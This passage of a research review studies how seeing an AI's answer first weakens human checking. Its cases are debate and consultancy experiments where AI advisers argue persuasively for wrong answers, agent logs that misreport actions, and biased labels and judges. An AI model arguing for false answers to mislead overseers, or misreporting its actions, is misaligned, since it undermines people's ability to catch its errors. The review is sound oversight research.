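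To find out why, they reanalysed Bowman's data. On exam-style factual questions, people whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people whose answer was wrong. In a replication the gap was wider, 3.6 against 5.8. People who restarted the conversation, which can test a model's consistency, were also less likely to be right.

Recchia and colleagues propose that many people used the simpler strategy of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, because each can answer questions the other can't, but it doesn't require the person to find a flaw in the model's output. The advantage should shrink as models become able to answer the questions that only the person could.

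People probably ask the model more when a question is hard, so the data don't show that long conversations did any harm. On reading comprehension questions, the length of the conversation made no difference, and people using the model again did better than the model alone. So the reanalysis weakens the case that people succeeded by cross-examining the model, but doesn't rule it out.

### Advisers who have to defend a wrong answer

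Researchers who study scalable oversight often use a setup called consultancy, in which one adviser, the consultant, tries to convince a judge that an assigned answer is right. The answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 50%, so judges have little reason to defer, and the setup mainly tests whether they can resist a persuasive argument for a false answer. In debate, by contrast, two advisers defend opposite answers and criticise each other's arguments.

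In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a story that only their advisers could read. With human advisers, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. With AI advisers, accuracy did not clearly differ between the two methods, partly because the models of the time were bad at finding evidence and at arguing for wrong answers.

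In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the models more persuasive by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using a scoring model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no adviser, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were. As consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because the extra persuasiveness helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending true answers, so they had more room to improve at defending false ones. In debates, extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more, and judges became more accurate.

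The judges in this part of the work were language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. Software also marked which of the debaters' quotes from the story were genuine, a safeguard that many real tasks lack. Without it, a debater could have made up a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right.

Debate also helps more than consultancy when people already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two among people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, who judged factual claims before and after a debate or a consultancy. In both groups, debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, and fewer people abandoned a correct belief for a wrong one.

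A real checker usually sees the model's own best answer, which is wrong much less than half the time. Recchia and colleagues call this setup open consultancy and used it in their second experiment. When they wrote their 2025 paper, they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method, including debate, had beaten open consultancy. The debate results show that hearing the other side protects people from a one-sided argument, but not that it helps them much when the adviser is usually right.

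### A reasonable process with a wrong result

A web-browsing AI agent can record every step it takes, so a person can check how it reached its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful such records are in three studies of a Microsoft agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

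In the first study, people supervised the agent on several tasks, such as calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong result. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order, and the participant believed the log although the browser showed only two.

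The second study used finished answers produced with GPT-4o. The researchers summarised the agent's work as a flowchart of its steps, a short text with citations, or a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

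When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. It usually was reasonable in outline, but the agent had made mistakes in individual steps. One participant complained about agents that cite their sources: "We can only validate by the path they go through". A person who follows that path sees the pages the agent opened and may never think of the ones it missed. This could be the closest thing to priming in this kind of work, because the record of the agent's steps affects which evidence the checker considers.

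In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and used answers from GPT-5. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new design and 35 of 48 with the old one. They also recognised wrong answers faster with the new design. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old one.

The researchers based the checklist on the agent's own record. If the record wrongly showed a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick, so people saw a second suggested answer derived from the first. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. All of these numbers are rough because the studies had so few participants. None of the studies had a group that worked out the answers without seeing the agent's, so we can't tell priming apart from reasonable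 trust in an agent that seemed competent.

Checkers don't always get a full record. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. The code was public for 83% of them, but the execution records or random seeds needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%.

### Code reviewers who look where the AI points

The clearest comparison with unaided checkers comes from code review, in which a developer reads a program and lists its problems. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from a review written by GPT-4.

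GPT-4's reviews caught 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers found a median of 50% whether they started from scratch or from GPT-4's reviews, so those who started from the reviews added very little to them. If they had kept all of GPT-4's finds and caught half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. That estimate is probably too high, since the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder than average, but 50% is still far below it.

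The developers mostly commented on the same lines as GPT-4. Across all the reviews, people who started from scratch commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for people who started from GPT-4's reviews.

The review more likely affected developers by directing their attention, as the AI's marks did for the radiologists reading mammograms, than by persuading them, because a list of problems isn't an argument that the rest of the program is fine. If they had trusted the list to be complete, they should have finished sooner than developers who worked alone, but they took about as long. They may also have spent their effort checking GPT-4's comments, many of which were about minor issues.

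So a suggestion can weaken a check even if it contains no errors. Everything on GPT-4's list could have been true, and the developers would still have missed problems they might have found alone.

Knowing that a machine wrote the code seems to matter less. *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, a 2026 eye-tracking experiment, gave some developers a program with a label saying that an AI tool had generated parts of it, and gave others the same code without the label. The label led developers to spend more time on the code but not to scrutinise it differently. A label like this doesn't show reviewers where to look for errors.

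Developers may prefer to see an AI review first, even though it narrows their attention. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two tools at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. One showed an AI review at the start, and the other helped only when the developer asked. Developers generally preferred the first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

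Some people also use one AI to check another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. According to the comments on one paper, the assessor used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to check several of the reviews' claims about the paper's code. This may well be more reliable than a quick look by a person, but it is not an independent human judgment, and different models often make the same mistakes.

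### Doctors who receive wrong written advice

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

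Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Some of the gap comes from missing out on good advice rather than from being misled, but how much is unknown because the trial had no unaided group.

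*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy to below the unaided baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what makes doctors change their minds. They had 46 doctors in dermatology answer questions alone, then see an AI's answer with its cited sources, judge whether each source supported the answer, and answer again. The doctors' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Like the people in Recchia's first experiment, they improved but did worse than if they had copied the AI, which was right in about 88% of these cases.

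The table shows what happened when either the doctor or the AI was right at first, but not both.

| | Doctor thought a source supported the AI | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors who had the right answer nearly always kept it when the AI suggested a wrong one and they saw no support for it. When they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, most of them gave up their own.

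The citations may have persuaded the doctors. Taking the sources into account was reasonable, since answers with a supportive source were more likely to be correct. But the doctors judged the sources after reading the AI's answer, and nobody randomly assigned which answers would seem well supported. A doctor who already found the answer convincing might have read more support into an ambiguous passage, which would be priming. To separate these explanations, other doctors could judge whether the same passages support each possible answer without knowing which one the AI had chosen.

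People don't seem to be good at recognising when an AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their rankings, but not whether it had improved them.

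Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who had access to GPT-4 with doctors who had only their usual resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did very well by itself. The doctors had to decide what to ask GPT-4 and what to do with its replies, so many of them may never have seen a clear suggested answer.

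Nobody seems to have established how much a fluent explanation adds to the influence of the answer itself. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, says confident prose plausibly worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier trials mostly scored the diagnoses and neglected how the explanations influenced doctors. To measure the explanation's effect separately, researchers need to compare the same wrong answer with and without its reasons.

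### These models were much weaker than current ones

Most of these experiments used models that are now far out of date. Participants in Recchia's first experiment talked to GPT-3.5, although the paper also says an early version of GPT-4 wrote the arguments for both sides. The second experiment used that early GPT-4. The code reviews came from GPT-4, the debates from GPT-4-Turbo, and the medical advice in the Pakistani trial from GPT-4o.

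The dermatology study used Llama-4 Scout, and its researchers also compared several models on cases published after the models' training. When the models could look up sources, Llama 4 answered 62% of the questions on these cases correctly and GPT-5 answered 81%. The last of the three agent studies used GPT-5, and the 45 scientists assessed reviews by slightly newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than all these models.

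Better models make fewer mistakes, so people who accept their answers will be right more often. But checkers will have fewer chances to learn what the mistakes look like. Some ways of catching errors may also stop working. Many of the successful participants in Recchia's first experiment relied on the model contradicting itself, and a more capable model may give the same wrong answer however the question is phrased. The AI consultants in the 2023 study were poor at defending wrong answers, and there is little reason to expect current models to share that weakness.

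## Do scores and labels change when people see the model's answer first?

Researchers usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with labels that people have given to the same items, and they count any mismatch as an error. Labelling thousands of items from scratch is slow, so many projects have a model draft the labels and pay people to correct them. Any errors those people miss remain in the labels used for testing.

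Suppose model A labels 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong. Checkers who see its labels fix 50 of these errors and change nothing else. The finished labels still contain A's other 50 errors, so anyone who tests A against these labels will count only the errors that the checkers fixed and measure an error rate of 5% instead of 10%.

Now suppose model B gets only 80 items wrong, and its errors are unrelated to A's. On the 50 items with wrong labels, B is right on 46 but is marked wrong. The last column of the table shows the results if people labelled the items without seeing a draft and made errors on 8% of them, independently of both models.

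| | True figure | Labels corrected from A's draft | Labels made from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's error rate | 10% | 5% | 16% |
| Model B's error rate | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| Share of labels that are wrong | – | 5% | 8% |

The corrected labels are more accurate than the ones made from scratch, but scoring the two models against them puts the models in the wrong order. The errors in the scratch labels lower both models' scores without favouring either. So correcting a model's drafts may work well for producing training data but badly for testing that model.

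### Correcting a parser's grammar

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured this inflation for parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence. Parsers link each word to the word it depends on and label the relation between them, such as direct object of a verb.

Five MIT students annotated 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. They had two months of training and five months of shared experience on a similar project. For each sentence, one student made labels from scratch, a second reviewed those labels, a third reviewed the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the RBG parser. Reviewers didn't know where the labels came from, and they had to delete a mark beside each word to approve it, so they couldn't just skip a line. The table shows how often each parser got both the dependency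 and the relation right, according to each set of reviewed labels.

| Source of the draft | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well on labels that started from a student's draft, but each scored about three or four points higher than the other on labels that started from its own draft. Turbo's measured error rate fell by 39%. Each parser also scored higher on labels drafted by the other parser than on labels drafted by a student, because the two parsers made some of the same mistakes.

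Higher scores don't prove that the labels were worse, since a reviewer might accept a reasonable analysis that a student would not have chosen. To check this, the fifth student ranked the competing labels without knowing their source, and preferred the student-drafted ones in 57% to 64% of disagreements. That share was 74% to 85% when the reviewer had approved something that only one parser proposed, but 52% to 58% when both parsers had proposed it. Most of the drop in label quality seems to have come from choices peculiar to one parser.

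These results challenged the standard practice of having annotators correct a program's output. In 1993, the team behind the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled English, had found that correcting a program's part-of-speech tags was faster than tagging from scratch and gave better results. Many later projects followed its example. The team's annotators agreed on 96.5% of tags when they corrected a program's output and 92.8% when they started from scratch. But annotators who leave the same error in a draft also agree with each other, so the higher agreement doesn't show how much the tags improved.

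Berzak and colleagues point out that the 1993 annotators had less experience, and that their own study added a review of the labels made from scratch. Both results may well be right, because a draft can help people who would otherwise make many mistakes and harm the work of people who would have done better than the draft.

By 2016, the best parsers matched human labels on news text about as closely as trained people matched each other. Researchers were competing over small improvements, so a gain of three or four points from the labelling method could easily determine which parser looked best.

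### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, was for years one of the most widely used tests in computer vision. Its creators searched the web for each class, for example with the query "whippet dog". They then showed crowdworkers a grid of the results and asked them to select every image that contained a whippet. Each image therefore had a proposed label before anyone looked at it. The workers only approved or rejected that label, and they didn't know what the other classes were.

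In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) say that asking people whether an image shows a particular label is a "somewhat leading question". ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a non-expert who sees a terrier and is asked whether it is one particular breed has little reason to say no.

In a study of 10,000 ImageNet images, researchers collected about 14 possible labels for each image from its original label and the predictions of ten models, then asked workers separately whether each one applied. For nearly 40% of the images, workers approved some other label at least as often as the official one. Even when workers thought an image showed a single object, they often approved as many as ten classes for it. Other workers saw the most popular labels side by side and chose one for the main object. This greatly reduced the confusion, and their choice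 matched the official label on about 80% of images.

If workers can't reject a wrong label, the dataset's accuracy depends on the search engine. Some pictures officially labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, mainly show what people would call a military uniform. Models still tend to predict "pickelhaube" for these pictures, probably because they have learned that uniforms and helmets appear together in that class. These predictions count as correct, so models score higher by learning a quirk of the dataset.

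Tsipras and colleagues also asked workers to judge the models' predictions. Workers approved the best models' predictions almost as often as the official labels, even though those models fell well short of perfect scores. Some of the predictions counted as errors were good labels. But workers may also have been unable to spot the remaining errors, in which case their approval could no longer measure further progress.

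The ImageNet workers may have approved wrong labels without being primed by them. A person who can't tell two terriers apart will approve either breed, even if the suggested label doesn't change how they see the dog. The labels are just as unreliable either way, and progress measured against them can be misleading. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels with a more careful procedure and found that recent models' gains were substantially smaller than when measured with the original labels.

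### The dispute over reference translations

People who grade machine translation often don't know the source language, so they compare the machine's version with a professional's translation, called a reference. But the same sentence can have several good translations, and a grader who has read one may mark down the others.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had 20 native English speakers grade the same 100 machine translations from Chinese on a five-point scale. Each of four groups of five graders saw reference translations by a different team of translators. The groups' average scores were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you". It averaged 3.4 when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.0 when the reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself".

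Graders with the same reference also agreed with each other slightly more than graders with different references (0.197 versus 0.163, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Fomicheva and Specia reported that this difference was statistically significant and concluded that the reference strongly biased the graders.

A year later, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found several mistakes in the earlier paper's margin-of-error calculations. After they corrected these, the margins for the two agreement figures overlapped. The average scores were also weaker evidence than they had looked, because the four groups' averages differed by at most 0.76 points, while graders within one group, who had used the same references, differed by as much as 0.97.

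Ma and colleagues then ran a more direct test on the same 100 translations and another 70 from English to Spanish. Crowdworkers graded each translation twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against a copy of the machine's output corrected by a professional who could see the source text. The corrected copy should differ from the machine's version only where the machine was wrong. If graders penalise unusual wording, a good translation with unusual wording should score well against the corrected copy and badly against the ordinary reference.

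This rarely happened. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885 for Chinese and 0.854 for Spanish. BLEU, an automatic measure that counts matching strings of words, had correlations of only 0.399 and 0.588 with the scores against the corrected copy. Ma and colleagues found no significant evidence of reference bias.

The studies differ in design as well as statistics. The 2016 study had five graders for each reference and looked for bias in how much they agreed. It also selected sentences whose machine translations were much closer to some references than to others, which should make any bias easier to find. The 2017 study screened its graders for consistency, averaged at least 15 ratings for each translation, and compared the scores themselves.

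The later design seems better, and makes a large bias unlikely when many careful graders judge each translation, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one. One of the few exceptions in the Spanish data was a correct translation that scored badly. The source was "a straightforward man"; the machine translation used the Spanish for "simple", and the reference used the Spanish for "sincere". The graders noticed a real difference in meaning, but without the source they couldn't tell that both versions were acceptable.

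### Labels drafted by language models

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers chose labels that depend on interpretation. Most of the experiment used 200 quotes from New Yorkers discussing vaccines and the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each quote with whichever of 20 themes applied. Some worked alone, and others saw labels that GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 had suggested.

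When people worked alone, the majority's choices matched 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. People were also more confident in their answers, but no faster.

The researchers then graded the models against the majority's labels using F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones.

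| Model under test | Labels by people working alone | Labels by people who saw that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The suggestions also changed which motives seemed common in the community. People working alone found four quotes in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which moved data from the rarest motive to one of the most common.

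Some of this increase may not be bias. The people who worked alone often disagreed with each other, so their labels probably understate how good the models were, like the scratch labels in the table about models A and B. With 20 themes to consider, they may also have missed some that the suggestions correctly pointed out. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to distinguish real improvements from errors that people had accepted. But the increase is too large to ignore, and a research team with only the assisted labels would have no sign that anything was wrong. Agreement between annotators, the usual sign of reliable labels, also rose. When the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's suggestions, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%.

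People overlook a lot when they label on their own. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators read more than 10,000 short texts and marked what each revealed about the speaker. An expert later reviewed the texts where the annotators and a language model disagreed. In that subset, the annotators' labels were nearly always right, but in most categories they had missed many cases, often about half. The model had caught some of these, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Because the subset contains only disagreements, it overstates how often people miss things overall.

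### When drafts help

The evidence on speed is mixed. *AnnoABSA* (2026) reports that people labelling the opinions in reviews took 24 seconds per example with a language model's suggestions and 35 without. It cites another study in which suggestions cut the time to label propaganda in tweets by 73%. But *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), which tested detailed labels for the meaning of sentences, found no real gain in speed, as did Schroeder's experiment. Suggestions may save more time when most of the work is writing out the label than when people still have to read and interpret a passage.

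That study of sentence meanings did find that drafts helped people produce more complete annotations, and concluded that they preserved human judgment. Drafts can also make labels more accurate when the model is good. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. The model was right 95% of the time, and teachers who saw its suggestions tended to follow them and became more accurate. Following such a good model would be expected to improve accuracy, so this result doesn't show that the teachers could catch the 5% of questions it got wrong.

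*SciPaths* (2026) comes closest to a test that looked for bias and found none. Its annotators identified the earlier contributions that a scientific discovery had depended on. Some worked without help, while others drafted their own answer and then consulted a language model. Agreement between pairs of annotators was similar with and without help, at 69% to 78% for identifying the contributions. This is only weak evidence that the models had no influence, because the annotators consulted different models, which could have influenced them in different directions. Drafting an answer first may also have protected them from being influenced.

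### Checking an automated grader

People also check grades given by machines. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how well 1,339 Greek teachers do this. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI system. The score was always wrong. The exercise had five parts, and the teacher had a list of which were correct, so it was easy to work out the right score, which was either 8 or 2. The teachers then gave their own score.

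When the work deserved 8, teachers' scores were off by 1.4 points on average if the 5 they saw had supposedly come from a colleague, and by 1.6 if it had supposedly come from an AI. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the work deserved 2, the source made no significant difference. Teachers were more willing to leave a harsh score in place if they thought it came from a machine, particularly one they thought was competent. By contrast, the volunteers who compared faces followed computer and human labels equally.

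Goulas and colleagues say that teachers in all groups anchored strongly on the suggested score. That is plausible, but every teacher saw a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how far off their own scores would have been without one. A teacher might also give partial credit for effort.

AI researchers face the same problem when they use one language model to grade another's answers. To show that the judge is reliable, they usually report how often people agree with it. *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of models that help factory workers find defects, used GPT-5 as its judge. Five experts saw 370 of GPT-5's scores with its explanations and said whether they agreed, which they did 93.8% of the time. The paper acknowledges that having experts score the answers without seeing GPT-5's scores would have reduced anchoring, but says this would have been too laborious.

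An agreement rate of 93.8% could come from a good judge or a fairly bad one. If the judge scored 15% of the answers wrongly, and the experts objected to 40% of those scores and none of the correct ones, they would agree with it 94% of the time.

*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a slightly lower figure, but it is better evidence because the AI judge's verdicts couldn't have influenced the human labels. Two of the paper's authors labelled 100 outputs as valid or invalid without seeing the judge's verdicts or reasons, and agreed with it on 91%. The judge had passed exactly half of the outputs, so guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. The agreement beyond chance was 0.82 of the maximum possible. The two authors may still have been inclined to favour their own judge.

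Even when nobody is anchored, high agreement can hide a failure to find errors. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), language models checked a grammar test made of paired sentences, one of which was supposed to be better than the other. A panel of models agreed with the majority of human judges on 95% of the pairs, more than a panel of five people did. But about 5.5% of the pairs were faulty by the human judges' standard, and the models caught only about one in nine of these. Since most pairs were fine, a checker could reach high agreement while rarely flagging any. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) argues that an earlier score left in an AI judge's prompt compromises the judge's independence, so AI judges may need protection from suggestions too.

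People's labels depend on what they see of an automated grader's work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a Google DeepMind system that checks facts by searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about it and giving a verdict. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, the system was right 87.7% of the time and individual human raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time.

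The researchers gave raters different parts of the system's output for these harder sentences. Raters relied on the system too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. When they saw only the search results and quoted evidence, they did better where the system was right and no worse where it was wrong. Using the system's verdicts when it was confident, and human raters with this evidence when it wasn't, brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. As the raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more suggestive kinds of assistance made them less accurate than they were on their own.

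## How much is a checker's approval worth once they have seen the answer?

The experts who saw GPT-5's scores in *RobustMAD* agreed with nearly all of them, and the researchers offered this as a reason to trust the scores. Courts reason in much the same way when lawyers and a judge have listened to a recording and found no fault with the police transcript. The argument against relying on such approvals has four steps:

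1. A checking procedure counts a person's approval as evidence for an answer, on top of the fact that a machine or a detective gave that answer.
2. The person sees the answer before judging it.
3. Seeing the answer makes the person more likely to approve it if it is wrong.
4. The approval is therefore weaker evidence than the procedure assumes.

Step 1 isn't true of every procedure. A company may want an employee to sign a report only so that someone is responsible for it, or may want a person to catch absurdities such as the claim that an officer turned into a frog. But the legal checks on police transcripts rely on separate judgments by lawyers, judges and jurors, so a phrase they all accept seems to have passed several checks.

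Step 2 is usually true, and letting people hear the evidence before they see the suggested answer doesn't change that unless someone uses their first judgment. All 50 students in the 2021 experiment with the Bain call first listened without a suggested wording, and about half still accepted "I shot the prick" when they saw it later.

How much seeing the answer first weakens a check depends on the task. If a machine proposes two factors of a large number, even someone who could never have found them can check them reliably by multiplying, and seeing the factors first won't make a wrong product look right. When the evidence is unclear, a suggested answer can mislead the checker. Radiologists missed many more abnormal chest X-rays when an AI had labelled them normal.

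Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because seeing an answer can also make people more likely to approve it when it is right. Approval becomes weaker evidence only if approvals of wrong answers grow by a larger factor than approvals of right ones. The conclusion also assumes that nobody has allowed for the effect. If a hospital knows how often its radiologists approve the AI's errors when they have seen its answer first, it can give their approval the right weight.

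### A worked example

The likelihood ratio compares the two approval rates:

likelihood ratio = P(checker approves | answer is right) / P(checker approves | answer is wrong).

The vertical bar means "given that". A ratio of 1 makes the approval worthless as evidence, because the checker approves wrong answers as readily as right ones. To apply the ratio, turn the probability that the answer is right into odds and multiply:

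odds after approval = odds before approval × likelihood ratio.

The 2021 experiment gives rough figures if "I can't breathe" is treated as a correct transcript and "I shot the prick" as a wrong one. This is only an assumption for the arithmetic, since Fraser and Kinoshita think it quite possible that the caller said no words at all.

Suppose a transcript has a 75% chance of being right before anyone checks it, or odds of 3 to 1. Among students who saw a phrase as a suggestion, 84% accepted the plausible one when it came first, and about 50% accepted the wrong one. They were therefore about 1.7 times as likely to accept the plausible phrase as the wrong one (0.84 / 0.50). If one of these primed listeners accepts the transcript, the odds that it is right rise to about 5 to 1, or 83%.

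When the students listened cold, 36% of one group wrote the plausible phrase, and none of the 50 wrote the wrong one. By a common rule of thumb, the true rate for the wrong phrase could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of people, which is 6% here. The ratio of the two rates is then at least 0.36 / 0.06 = 6, so a cold match raises the odds to at least 18 to 1, or about 95%.

| | If the phrase is right | If the phrase is wrong | Likelihood ratio | A 75% chance becomes |
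|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold listener writes the phrase | 36% | at most 6% | at least 6 | at least 95% |
| Cold listener doesn't write it | 64% | at least 94% | about 0.7 | about 67% |
| Primed listener accepts the phrase | 84% | about 50% | about 1.7 | about 83% |
| Primed listener rejects it | 16% | about 50% | about 0.3 | about 49% |

These figures are only an illustration. The 36% is nine people out of 25, and the rate among all 50 students was closer to a third. Coming up with a phrase is also harder than accepting one, so priming may not explain the whole gap between 1.7 and 6.

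The choice of wrong phrase matters even more. Cold listeners are very good at exposing an error like "I shot the prick", which hardly anyone hears without a suggestion. They would be much worse at exposing one that many people hear without a suggestion. If a quarter of cold listeners wrote the wrong phrase, as with "bank account" in the "pact" experiment, and 36% wrote the right one, a match would have a ratio of only about 1.4, lower than the primed listener's 1.7.

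### Rejections can be stronger evidence than approvals

Cold listeners have the advantage only when they write the same phrase, which is fairly rare. Nearly two thirds of them failed to write the plausible phrase, so a failure to match is weak evidence against a transcript and lowers the 75% only to about 67%. A primed listener's rejection lowers it to about 49%, because people rarely reject a phrase that fits the sound after seeing it.

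Counting both verdicts, the primed listener isn't clearly worse than the cold one. Information theory measures in bits how much an answer reduces uncertainty, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. With these figures, the primed listener's verdict provides about 0.08 bits on average. The cold listener's provides between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on whether the rate for the wrong phrase is 6% or zero. All of these values are low, as one would expect when a single person listens to four seconds of heavy breathing.

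The same thing happens whenever a suggestion makes someone more willing to say yes without changing how well they can tell right from wrong. In the earlier "know" example, the transcript lowered the likelihood ratio for a yes from about 2.2 to 1.7. It also lowered the ratio for a no from about 0.45 to 0.32, which made a no stronger evidence against the transcript.

Once checkers have seen the answer, their rejections are therefore stronger evidence than their approvals, and an organisation that relies on approvals and treats rejections as a nuisance is making a mistake. If one checker objects to a transcript, a supervisor might ask them to listen again. But in Clements's study, more people accepted the wrong phrases on a second listen, so the request could remove the most useful evidence the check had produced.

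### Why a second checker may add little

Suppose a machine gets 100 transcripts wrong, and two checkers each miss 50 of the errors. The number of errors that get past both will be as low as 25 only if the errors the first checker misses are no harder than average for the second to catch.

The errors that the first checker missed are probably harder to catch, because the second checker reads the same plausible words and hears the same bad recording. If the second checker misses 90% of them, 45 get through instead of 25. A second checker who hasn't seen the transcript would still struggle with some of the recordings, but might miss only 40% of these errors, leaving 20.

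A second primed approval adds little evidence when the two checkers tend to miss the same errors. In the transcript example, the first approval raised the probability that the transcript was right from 75% to 83%. If the checkers' verdicts were related only through the truth of the transcript, a second approval would multiply the odds by 1.7 again and raise the probability to 89%. But if the second checker approves 95% of the right transcripts and 90% of the wrong ones that the first has approved, the second approval multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the probability rises to 84%.

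A second checker's approval can add little even if they don't know what the first one decided. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which one person tells a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, and millions of others tell by its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the head-watcher says a particular chicken is female and the millions all say it is male, the chances are still about even. The millions were bound to agree with each other because they use the same method, even if each of them discovered it separately. Two checkers working in separate rooms from the same wrong transcript have a milder version of this problem, since the transcript can lead both to the same mistake.

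### Gurus and their followers

Philosophers have discussed this problem as a question about experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson who hears experts disagree should side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs. But someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing it repeated by any number of followers.

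To show this, Goldman calculates how much a second opinion should change the odds that a claim is true. If X already believes the claim, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is false).

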